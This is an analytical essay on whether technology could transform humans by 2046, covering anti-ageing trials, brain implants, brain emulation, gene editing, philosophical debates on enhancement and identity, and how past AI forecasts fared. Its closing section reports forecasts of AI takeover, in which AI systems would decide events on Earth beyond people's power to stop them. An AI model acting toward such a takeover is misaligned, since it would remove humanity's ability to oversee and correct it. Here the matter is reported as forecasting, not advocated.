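Making discovery nine times as fast adds at most one generation of treatments, while cutting trials to a year adds eight to ten more. But scientists can start on the next treatment before the current one is approved. If they started once they had four years of trial results, three generations would fit from 2027 instead of two. Companies can also test hundreds of different treatments at the same time, so medicine could improve a great deal in two generations.

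De Grey's argument doesn't need many rounds of treatment if the first is powerful, because a treatment that added twenty healthy years would leave plenty of time to develop the second. But nobody has yet shown that any drug slows ageing in people, which is a serious problem for Kurzweil's dates. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, quotes a heading from Kurzweil's latest book, "Diligent People Will Achieve Longevity Escape Velocity by Around 2030". A drug that could do this for the public by 2030 would normally be in large, late trials by now, but the most promising approach has results from three people.

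### What could shorten trials

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the statistics support this. A trial must record about 630 deaths to reliably detect a treatment that cuts the death rate by 20%, but only about 65 to detect one that halves it. With 10,000 volunteers, half of them untreated and dying at 2% a year, detecting the weaker effect would take about three and a half years and detecting the stronger one about five months.

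His example is the COVID vaccines, which he says regulators approved in nine months. They had unusual advantages, because the disease was spreading fast enough to infect many volunteers within weeks, and governments paid for factories before the results came in. A treatment for ageing might take years to show any effect on deaths, and its harms could emerge slowly too. The main fear about reprogramming is cancer, which can take a decade to appear, so a one-year trial could not rule it out.

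Researchers could save more time with a blood test that showed how fast someone was ageing, because a trial could measure the change after six months without waiting for deaths. Several such tests exist, based on chemical marks on DNA, but nobody has shown that lowering the score lengthens life. A drug might change the marks without slowing ageing. Amodei thinks a reliable measure is perhaps the most important thing still missing. Proving that one works would take a long study, though researchers could use blood samples that other studies stored decades ago.

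Regulators could approve treatments on early evidence and keep checking them afterwards, or some countries could allow trials that others forbid. AI might build better models of human organs, which would help screen out drugs that would fail. Nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so raising the success rate could matter as much as shortening trials. An average trial length of four years seems possible by the 2030s if governments want it, but an average of one year seems very unlikely for treatments that healthy people would take for life.

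### Implants and nanorobots

Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain and turn them into commands for a machine. Before 2024, a few dozen people had received long-term experimental implants, nearly all of them paralysed. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, implanted its first patient in January 2024 and had reported about twenty patients by early 2026. Its device has 1,024 electrodes on threads thinner than a hair, which a robot sews into the brain.

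Brain implants have changed some patients' lives. Neuralink's first patient, who can't move his arms or legs, plays chess and video games by imagining moving a cursor. He reached about 8 bits a second, compared with around 10 for an able-bodied person using a mouse. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that their implant had turned a man's attempts to speak into words with about 97% accuracy, after motor neurone disease had made his speech almost unintelligible. It worked at about 32 words a minute, while ordinary conversation runs at about 150, or roughly 39 bits a second.

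These devices restore part of an ability that the patient has lost. A healthy person would gain almost nothing from them, because hands and voices already work at least as well without surgery. More electrodes might not change that. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that human behaviour, from typing to solving puzzles, runs at only about 10 bits a second, although the eyes take in vastly more. If thinking itself sets that limit, a faster connection to a computer would not raise it. However, the estimate measures only behaviour, and a link that reached deeper into the brain might use activity that never shows in what people do.

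Kurzweil's merger would need far denser connections than surgeons can make with wires. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measure of progress. It found that the amount of data researchers can record from neurons at once has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, mostly in animals. At that rate, implants would go from 1,024 channels today to about 230,000 in twenty years. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has some 16 billion neurons, and implants would take about sixty years to reach one channel for each.

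He expects tiny robots to solve this in the 2030s by travelling through the blood to the brain. The smallest robots that can sense, compute and move on their own, which American engineers reported in 2025, measure about 0.2 by 0.3 millimetres. That is too big to fit through a capillary, which is less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide. Researchers have built much smaller devices, including folded DNA that releases a drug at a tumour in mice, but these carry out one chemical step and can't exchange data with a computer.

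A 2025 experiment at MIT came closer to what Kurzweil describes. Researchers attached wireless electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into mice. The immune cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where the researchers powered them with light to stimulate nearby neurons. This showed that electronics can reach the brain through the blood without surgery. Kurzweil's plan would require millions or billions of such devices that can also read signals, identify which neuron they are next to, and stay safe for decades. As Sarosiek objects, Kurzweil's plan for linking the brain to the cloud assumes breakthroughs in neuroscience that nobody has made. Animal tests might lead to a useful medical device by 2046, but a link that healthy people would choose to have will probably take longer.

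### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would leave the body behind. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would contain the memory because it would reproduce the brain processes that store it.

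To build a brain emulation, researchers have to map how the neurons connect, find out how they behave and run the resulting model on a computer. Mapping requires a dead brain, which they preserve, cut into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

| Brain | Neurons | What researchers have mapped |
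|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | All of it, about ten times |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | All of it |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with some 120,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% |

Software errors make even the human figure generous. Of about 16,000 neurons in that piece, people have fully checked 104.

The cost of mapping a neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map, finished in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. If the cost kept halving about every five years, as it has on average since 1986, it would still be roughly half a trillion dollars in 2046. Human neurons are also larger and more tangled than those of a young zebrafish. But AI now traces neurons with at most a tenth as many serious errors as before,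 so the cost could fall much faster than it has so far. Storing the images would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which is more than two billion one-terabyte drives, though new compression methods can shrink such data up to 128-fold.

A wiring map alone isn't enough to simulate a brain, because it shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they respond or how they change with experience. Biologists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for forty years, but the best models reproduce only some of its movements. Models of the whole fruit-fly brain correctly predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. Supercomputers have run networks of nearly human size, but with simplified neurons and invented connections, so those runs tested the computers rather than the theory of the brain.

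Researchers would like to record every neuron in a living animal to learn how neurons behave. They have recorded about 80% of them in young zebrafish and half in the roundworm, but too slowly to catch single signals. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in mammals will remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future. They propose to learn the link between structure and behaviour in small animals and then apply it to maps of larger brains. That might work, but it would have to succeed first in the worm and the fly, and fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

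Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the first roadmap for the field, built a statistical model in 2014 that put the middle estimate for a human emulation at around 2060, if it proves possible. Amodei expects many other advances within a decade of powerful AI, but thinks emulation probably won't arrive in that time. An emulation by 2046 would need AI to transform neuroscience soon, and even then the first few copies would change little for most people. Whether a copy would be the same person as the original is a philosophical question.

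### Changing genes

Doctors can already edit patients' genes. In 2023 regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease in which doctors remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them and return them. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare and often fatal liver disorder, using an edit that they and their partners had designed for his mutation in about six months. This is the kind of speed Amodei has in mind. But both diseases come from a fault in one gene, and both treatments target cells that doctors can reach fairly easily. Thousands of genetic differences influence intelligence, each very slightly, and nobody knows how to change so many in the billions of cells of an adult brain.

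Parents can influence more cells at once by choosing among embryos. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) clinics have long screened embryos for single-gene diseases, and some companies now add scores for traits that depend on many genes, including intelligence. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the best-scoring of ten embryos would raise a child's expected IQ by about 2.5 points over the average embryo. Newer scores may do better, and some companies claim several points more. Gains of that size would be hard to notice in any one child, and selecting for a high score may also bring unwanted traits.

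Editing an embryo could in theory do much more, because every cell in the body would inherit the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child from an edited embryo was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and many countries ban the practice. Edits can hit the wrong part of the DNA or reach only some of the cells. A few American start-ups have begun research on safer methods.

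Even a perfect method of genetically enhancing embryos would come too late to change most adults by 2046, because only children born by the end of 2028 will be 18 by the end of 2046. If every embryo conceived from January 2027 onwards were enhanced, the first children would be born that autumn. By the end of 2046, about 165 million of the world's nearly seven billion adults would be enhanced, or roughly 2%. If only one couple in a hundred used the method, the share would be about 0.02%. Faster laboratory work wouldn't shorten the eighteen years children take to grow up.

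### How far along each change is

The table ranks these changes from the most to the least advanced. The last column is a judgement about most people, not the first patients.

| Change | Furthest point so far | Prospect for most people by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Gene editing for single-gene diseases | Approved treatment | Very good for some patients, irrelevant to most people |
| Embryo selection | On sale, with small effects | Too few adults to matter |
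| AI-designed drugs | Promising mid-stage trials | Likely to bring better treatments |
| Brain implants | Small trials that restore movement and speech | Useful for many disabled people, little gain for others |
| Reprogramming of single organs | Safety data from three patients | Plausible treatments for some diseases of old age |
| Embryo editing | Three known children, from an experiment most scientists condemned | Too few adults to matter |
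| Escape velocity | No treatment that slows human ageing | Unlikely, but the likeliest of the radical changes |
| Nanorobots linking brains to computers | Simple devices in mice | Very unlikely |
| Human brain emulation | Partial models of worms and flies | Very unlikely |

AI could move longevity escape velocity up this list more easily than the two entries below it. Some treatments already lengthen the lives of mice and rats, and one strong result in people would bring in money and volunteers within months. For escape velocity to count as a transformation by 2046, that result would probably have to come before the mid-2030s, to leave time to test the treatment in other organs and give it to hundreds of millions of people.

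## Arguments over whether such changes would alter what it means to be human

A woman who lived to 150, or had an implant that did part of her thinking, would differ greatly from anyone alive today. Whether she would still be human depends on the meaning of the word, and people who argue about this often have different meanings in mind:

- A human can be a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Ancestry decides this, so someone with an artificial heart or an edited gene is as human as anyone else.
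- A human can be a being with certain capacities, such as language, reasoning, moral judgement and love. Newborn babies have few of these yet, and a machine might one day have some.
- A human can be a being with a certain moral status, whom nobody may kill, own or experiment on.
- A human can be someone who shares a condition: having parents they did not choose, depending on others, needing to work, ageing and dying.

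The table shows which of these each proposed change would affect.

| Change | Species | Capacities | Moral status | Shared condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy lives of 150 years | No | Little | No | Ageing, and how generations succeed one another |
| Edited embryos | Not from a few edits | Possibly | Disputed | Parents choose what used to be chance |
| Implants that add to thinking | No | Yes | Disputed | Little |
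| Uploading | Yes | Possibly | Disputed | Nearly all of it |
| Machines that outthink everyone | No | People lose their lead | Disputed | Dependence on machines |
| The end of necessary work | No | Some may fade from disuse | Not directly | Work, and being needed |

Critics of enhancement often warn about a new species, but most of these changes would leave the species alone and alter the shared condition.

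### Equality and a common nature

Transhumanists want to use technology to free people from their biological limits. In *Transhumanism*, a short *Foreign Policy* article, the political scientist Fukuyama (2004) argued that this might damage equality first. The Americans who declared all men equal in 1776 left out women and black people, and it took long struggles to establish that being human is enough to give someone equal rights. Fukuyama thinks equal rights depend on a belief that everyone shares an essence that matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. If some people changed that essence in themselves, they might claim greater rights than people who had not.

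The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that enhanced people and ordinary people could both have dignity. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) distinguished dignity as a right to basic respect from dignity as a kind of excellence, which people already have in very different degrees. Western societies have extended full moral status to one excluded group after another without taking it from anyone else. Bostrom also doubted that enhanced people would attack everyone else, since laws and institutions already prevent the tallest 90% of people from joining forces to enslave the shortest 10%.

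This history shows that societies can admit newcomers, but Fukuyama is also concerned about people who fall behind. Courts already let guardians make decisions for adults who can't understand their choices, and an enhanced majority might raise the standard for understanding. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan answered part of this worry by arguing that full moral status depends on passing a threshold, so people far above it have no more rights than people just above it. He was more concerned that enhanced people would design jobs and institutions to suit themselves, leaving others unable to take part. That could happen even if everyone kept the same legal rights.

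### Whether good traits depend on bad ones

Fukuyama also argues that human traits are so closely linked that changing one would change others in ways nobody could predict. He thinks people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and people without aggression couldn't defend themselves.

Buchanan, in *Human nature and enhancement*, replies that human nature contains bad characteristics as well as good ones, and that there is no reason to think removing some of the bad would endanger the good so much that it would be wrong to try. People can also judge which traits are good without appealing to human nature, and can see arrogance as bad even though it is natural. Groll and Lott quote the philosopher Frances Kamm's version of the point, that "the human and the good are distinct conceptual categories".

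Biology supports Fukuyama's argument in some cases. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. His argument is most convincing for personality, where nobody knows how traits depend on one another. It is least convincing against longer life, the most likely of the radical changes to the body, because natural selection has little effect on what happens after people have raised their children. Some genes that help the young may harm the old, so treatments for ageing could have drawbacks, but there is little reason to think that love or loyalty depends on dementia.

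### Children as gifts and children as designs

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to parents choosing their children's genes in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003). He accepted edits that prevent severe disease, because a child would almost certainly have agreed to them. Choosing talents is different, he argued, because it makes one person the partial author of another. The child can't reject her genes the way she could reject piano lessons, and in his view she may no longer feel that her life is her own.

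Bostrom answered that leaving a child's genes to chance is no better than letting parents choose them, and that health and intelligence usually give a child more choices. He also pointed out that people in the 1970s expected children conceived by IVF to suffer when they learned about their origins, and that this didn't happen. The comparison only partly answers Habermas, because IVF parents at that time weren't choosing their children's talents.

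*The "Future of human nature" according to Habermas* disputes the distinction Habermas's argument depends on, between what has grown and what someone has made. On this view, the boundary has already vanished because culture has always shaped human bodies. Dairy farming, for example, helped spread the genes that let adults digest milk. But dairy farmers were not designing particular children, so Habermas can still object to one person designing another.

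The American philosopher Michael Sandel rejected the autonomy argument but still opposed enhancement. Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, wrote that the real problem is a drive for mastery, which makes people forget that their talents are partly gifts. He expected three losses:

- Parents would learn less humility, because raising a child they did not choose teaches them to accept what they can't control.
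- People would carry more responsibility. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might blame him for being too short.
- The successful would feel less obligation to share, because they could no longer see their talents as luck.

Leon Kass, the bioethicist behind some of Garreau's Hell scenario, sympathised with the argument but observed in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003) that nature's gifts include smallpox and Alzheimer's disease, so gratitude for gifts doesn't tell anyone which ones to refuse. This criticism doesn't undermine Sandel's point about solidarity, which future surveys could test by measuring whether people become less willing to support the sick and poor as they gain more control over genes. But that point is about how people would treat one another, and it would apply even if every designed child were fully human.

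Kass also objected to the means of enhancement. Someone who overcomes fear by facing frightening things can understand how she changed, but a pill that removes the fear changes her without her effort or understanding. Similarly, he doubted that someone would know physics if a chip loaded a physics textbook into her brain. He didn't oppose every drug, since one that steadies a surgeon's hand, for instance, leaves the skill her own.

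### Minds that already include tools

Kass thought devices outside the body were less worrying, since people can see how these affect them and stop using them. The philosopher Andy Clark thinks the boundary of the body matters much less. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), he and Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To visit a museum, Otto looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts what he reads there.

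In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark argues that people have always joined their minds to tools and that their readiness to do so is part of human nature. Buchanan makes a similar point in an interview reprinted in Man Without Qualities' *Cognitive Enhancement* (2012), where he counts literacy, numeracy and computers as earlier enhancements.

If Clark is right, using technology to think does not make anyone less human, but it can give a company power over part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook contains only what he wrote, while a company can change an AI assistant overnight or withdraw it. If the assistant is part of the user's mind, that power is more troubling than power over a gadget. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement*, work on the ethics of enhancement deals overwhelmingly with drugs, surgery and genes, but on Clark's view assistants deserve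 as much attention.

A tool can also replace thinking instead of extending it. A student who hands in an AI-written essay that she can't defend has delegated the thinking. By contrast, Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professional Go players' own decisions became better and more original after programs surpassed humans at the game.

### Whether an uploaded person would survive

The tools Clark describes add to the brain, whereas uploading would replace it. Human brain emulation by 2046 is very unlikely, but Chalmers points out that the question of uploading already matters to people who pay to have their brains preserved after death, because they can leave instructions about what to do with them.

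David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing neurons one at a time with circuits that do exactly the same job. The patient behaves just as before. If consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded, a patient might see only in black and white yet sincerely insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he thinks consciousness would remain. The argument depends on circuits being able to copy everything a neuron contributes to behaviour, and it shows that the alternatives are strange, not impossible.

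Even a conscious upload might not be the same person as the original. Two examples from Chalmers point to opposite conclusions. In the first, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month. It is hard to believe that he dies in any particular month, so he seems to survive all hundred. In the second, a machine scans Dave without harming him and creates a digital copy. The original, BioDave, would naturally keep his house and friends, and the copy, DigiDave, would seem to be a different person. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave lives, it is hard to see why killing BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave.

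In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that continuity of memories, plans and character, not identity, was what mattered in survival. On this view, both BioDave and DigiDave can preserve what matters in Dave's survival, even though they are two people and so can't both be identical to him.

Animalists hold that each of us is a living organism. Eric Olson, who defended the view in *The Human Animal* (1997), argued that there is an animal in your chair and that it seems to be thinking, so if you were something else, there would be two thinkers in the chair. Olson also says that if surgeons moved the thinking part of your brain into another body, you would stay behind in the unconscious body. This is awkward for animalism because most people would say that you went with the part that was moved.

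| Case | Chalmers | Parfit | Animalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual replacement | Dave probably survives | What matters survives | Dave dies once he is no longer a living organism |
| A scan that destroys the brain | Unsure, but leans towards survival | What matters survives | Dave dies |
| A copy made while Dave lives | Dave may survive as both | What matters continues in both | Dave is BioDave, and the copy is someone else |

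Chalmers expects most people to stop doubting that uploading preserves a person once their uploaded friends seem unchanged. They probably would, but their friends' behavior wouldn't be evidence that the friends had survived, because a perfect copy of a dead friend would behave the same way. If the animalists are right and everyone uploaded, everyone would have died. Implants that only add to the brain avoid this problem on all three views.

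### A life without a fixed end

Longer lives raise fewer doubts about identity, but Kass thinks they would damage the shape of a human life. If everyone had the body of a 30-year-old until the end, a son would never become stronger than his father, and older people would have little reason to make way for the young. He expects such a world to be hostile to children. Arithmetic partly supports him, since in a population of constant size, a quarter of people are under 20 if everyone lives to 80, but only 13% are if everyone lives to 150. Limiting how long anyone can hold a powerful post would help younger people advance, but it would not increase the share of children.

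The British philosopher Bernard Williams made a more general argument against living forever in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). His example comes from a Karel Čapek play about a woman who has been 42 for 300 years. She has grown bored and cold, and refuses to take any more of the elixir that keeps her alive. Williams thought that desires such as raising a child or finishing a book give people a reason to go on living. If an immortal person's character stays the same, she will eventually exhaust those desires. If it changes enough to keep her interested, her present desires give her no reason to want that future.

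John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that some pleasures don't wear out. People can enjoy good food, music, sex or prayer indefinitely if they leave enough time between occasions. A girl of ten also wants very little of what she will want at sixty but still has reason to grow up, which undermines the other half of Williams's argument.

Fischer's argument is stronger for any lifespan that medicine might provide. Even if nobody aged and everyone kept a death rate of one in a thousand a year, roughly that of a healthy young adult, half would die within about 700 years. Williams also accepted that death can come too early as well as too late. By 2046 nobody will have lived more than twenty years beyond today, so the change would come first from how long people expect to live. A woman of 30 who expected to reach 150 might put off having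 children.

### Purpose without necessary work

The Irish philosopher John Danaher argued in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people should welcome the end of most paid work, because so many jobs are insecure and take over the rest of life. But he worried about the loss of achievement. If machines cure the diseases and make the discoveries, people contribute less to anything that matters. People could respond by merging with machines to keep up, but Danaher preferred a world of games, in a broad sense that includes crafts and sports. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but the rules forbid it, and accepting that needless difficulty makes the achievement possible.

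In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagined a "solved world", in which technology can do everything better than people can. Activities outside work also lose their practical purpose, since a pill keeps people fit without exercise and a robot may be the better parent. He thought people could still have pleasure, rich experience, activities they enjoy for their own sake, goals they set themselves, and ties to other people and traditions. Those ties could give people things to do that a machine can't do for them, such as attending a friend's wedding.

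Kass would agree with some of this, although he opposes most of the technology. He wrote that the best activities, such as loving and learning, need no goal beyond themselves, and that no music lover would swap hearing Mozart for a pill that gave the same pleasure.

Evidence about people without work is mixed. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. People had plenty of free time and the workers' library had stopped charging for loans, yet borrowing roughly halved. But the villagers were also poor. Large lottery winners in Sweden, who can afford to work less, are more satisfied with their lives years after winning than similar people. Neither group lived in a society that needed nobody's work. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt warned of that outcome in *The Human Condition* (1958), calling it "a society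 of laborers without labor".

### What could change while bodies stay the same

Who belongs to the human species will hardly change by 2046, but the human condition could change a great deal, even without any medical advance, if machines did most necessary work. People have always depended on one another, but someone whose labour nobody needed would depend on others without being able to offer much in return, as children do, but without their expectation of growing out of it.

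People could also stop being the most capable thinkers, and this could happen before they no longer need to work. It requires only that better thinkers exist somewhere, while ending necessary work also requires robots, investment and years of adoption. Being surpassed in thinking would by itself count as a transformation, because human brains would no longer do most of the inventing.

Humans would not necessarily lose moral status if machines became more intelligent than them. Few people think that a brilliant person has a stronger right to life than an average one, so a still more brilliant machine would be no reason to take rights away from people. The risk of losing status is greater where people have justified their special status by their intelligence, as they often have when comparing themselves with animals.

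Board games suggest how people might react to machines that outperform them. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, retired in 2019, three years after losing to a computer, and said that even the best human now faced an opponent nobody could defeat. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and millions of people still play chess, mostly against one another. A scientist looking for a cancer drug could not take the same comfort in carrying on, because the purpose of her work is to find the drug.

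## Forecasts by experts, panels and markets, and how earlier ones turned out

Since the 1950s, people have predicted dates by which machines could outthink everyone. Nearly all the dates that have passed were too early. In the last two years, though, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests.

### Dates that have passed

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by 2000, and Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website,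 lists all four as failed predictions.

Some failed forecasts are much older than computers. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the American historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and took this as a law of technological change. By 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025.

The archive can't show how often predictions about AI come true, because it classes them only as falsified or open. Some of its verdicts are also harsh. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The archive cites the growth in the number of radiologists since then, which shows that his advice was bad but not how well AI reads scans. It also includes a 1970 quotation from *Life* magazine in which Minsky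 promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky later said he was misquoted. It lists Vinge's 1993 forecast as false because he wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. But Vinge also gave a range of 2005 to 2030, which hasn't ended.

A missed date doesn't show that the event will never happen. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. If Simon's 1965 forecast were wrong by the same factor, machines would be able to do all human work by about 2043. This calculation isn't a serious forecast, but it shows why the failures alone give sceptics little support.

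### Kurzweil's grades

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions about 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He therefore rated 86% as entirely or essentially correct.

Others have been less generous. The science journalist John Rennie complained in *IEEE Spectrum* that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal and that most of his predictions had too many loopholes to be proved wrong. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and they found about as many wrong as right. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 from the same book, and the volunteers judged more than half false.

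Getting half of a set of ten-year predictions right is respectable, because many of them described particular devices and habits. The twenty-year results are much worse, and they are the better guide to a forecast for 2045. Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions were plausible but too early. He expected computers to pass the Turing test routinely by 2019. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. In 1999 most experts thought his date of 2029 for human-level AI was far too early, but it now falls in the middle of the range of forecasts.

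### Always about twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 257 statements about AI's future, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever decade it was made in.

Forecasters have good reasons to choose a date about a generation away. It is close enough to interest readers and attract funding, but distant enough that few people will remember the forecast. A claim that the singularity will arrive within a generation therefore needs better support than the forecaster's confidence.

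Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, which suggested that expertise was useless for these forecasts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, noticed that their data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person reached the prediction, and they agreed with her correction.

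Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds expected the technology to arrive just in time for them. The writer Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law, after her and Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala also tested this idea by estimating when each forecaster would die and comparing that with the forecaster's date for AI. If people were picking the last date that could save them, the two dates should nearly coincide, but they were within five years of each other in only 22% of cases.

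This counts against the strict version of the law. A looser version, that most people expect the event within their own lifetimes, is hard to test, because a 40-year-old who says "twenty years" will probably still be alive then, whether or not she chose the date for that reason.

### When forecasters were too slow

Forecasters usually overestimated AI progress before 2025, but since then they have usually underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about eighteen months of results. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

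| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contests | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

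Todd had expected faster progress than most people on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. His worst miss was in mathematics, where he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for this was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have done it in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to confirm the result.

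Todd's method is simple and rather informal. He compares each published number with the outcome and, for his own five formal forecasts, checks whether the outcome fell within the range he gave. It did for three, and the other two forecasts were far too low. He didn't compute a single accuracy score for each group, and he judged company heads on loose public statements, which are easier to excuse.

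The misses are also not independent, because reasoning models improved mathematics, programming and time horizons together. A forecaster who underestimated reasoning models would miss on all three. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress would also make anyone who tends to expect more progress look like a better forecaster than they are. Todd himself says that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now. Those are better measures of how far human life has changed than test scores are.

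Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. Respondents expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the best result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, and AI reached 72.6%. Their only large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. They were forecasting only about a year ahead, and they had already seen one big jump in AI's performance in mathematics.

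Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, published her AI predictions for 2026 on 14 January. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were already much too conservative (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 448*).

Forecasts may still be too optimistic about ordinary research work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI completes much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than the forecasts imply. He writes that between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems finished 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* story or METR's trend predicted. This conflicts with Todd's results less than it seems to, because the largest misses Todd found were on tests with checkable answers.

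### What forecasters expect now

The largest survey with a published forecast of when human-level AI will arrive is the one AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those contacted. The Forecasting Research Institute polled a standing panel of experts and a group of superforecasters for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, combines thousands of individual guesses.

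In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would sooner give up all its human researchers than the AI. They also forecast "top-expert-dominating AI", which outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

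Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", by which he means that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and people could no longer stop them (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). In a later interview he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third, according to a Japanese news report (HeadTopics, 2026, *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*).

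| Who and when | What has to happen | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines could fully take over every occupation | Same | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
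| Metaculus, July 2026, about 1,800 people | "Weakly general" AI passes four set tests | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, about 1,900 people | General AI passes harder tests, one of them physical | None | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Same | 35–65% before 2028 |
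| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Present pace continues | About one in three within a year |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Companies build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |
| Hinton, November 2026 | AI becomes smarter than people | None stated | "Might" happen within 10 years |

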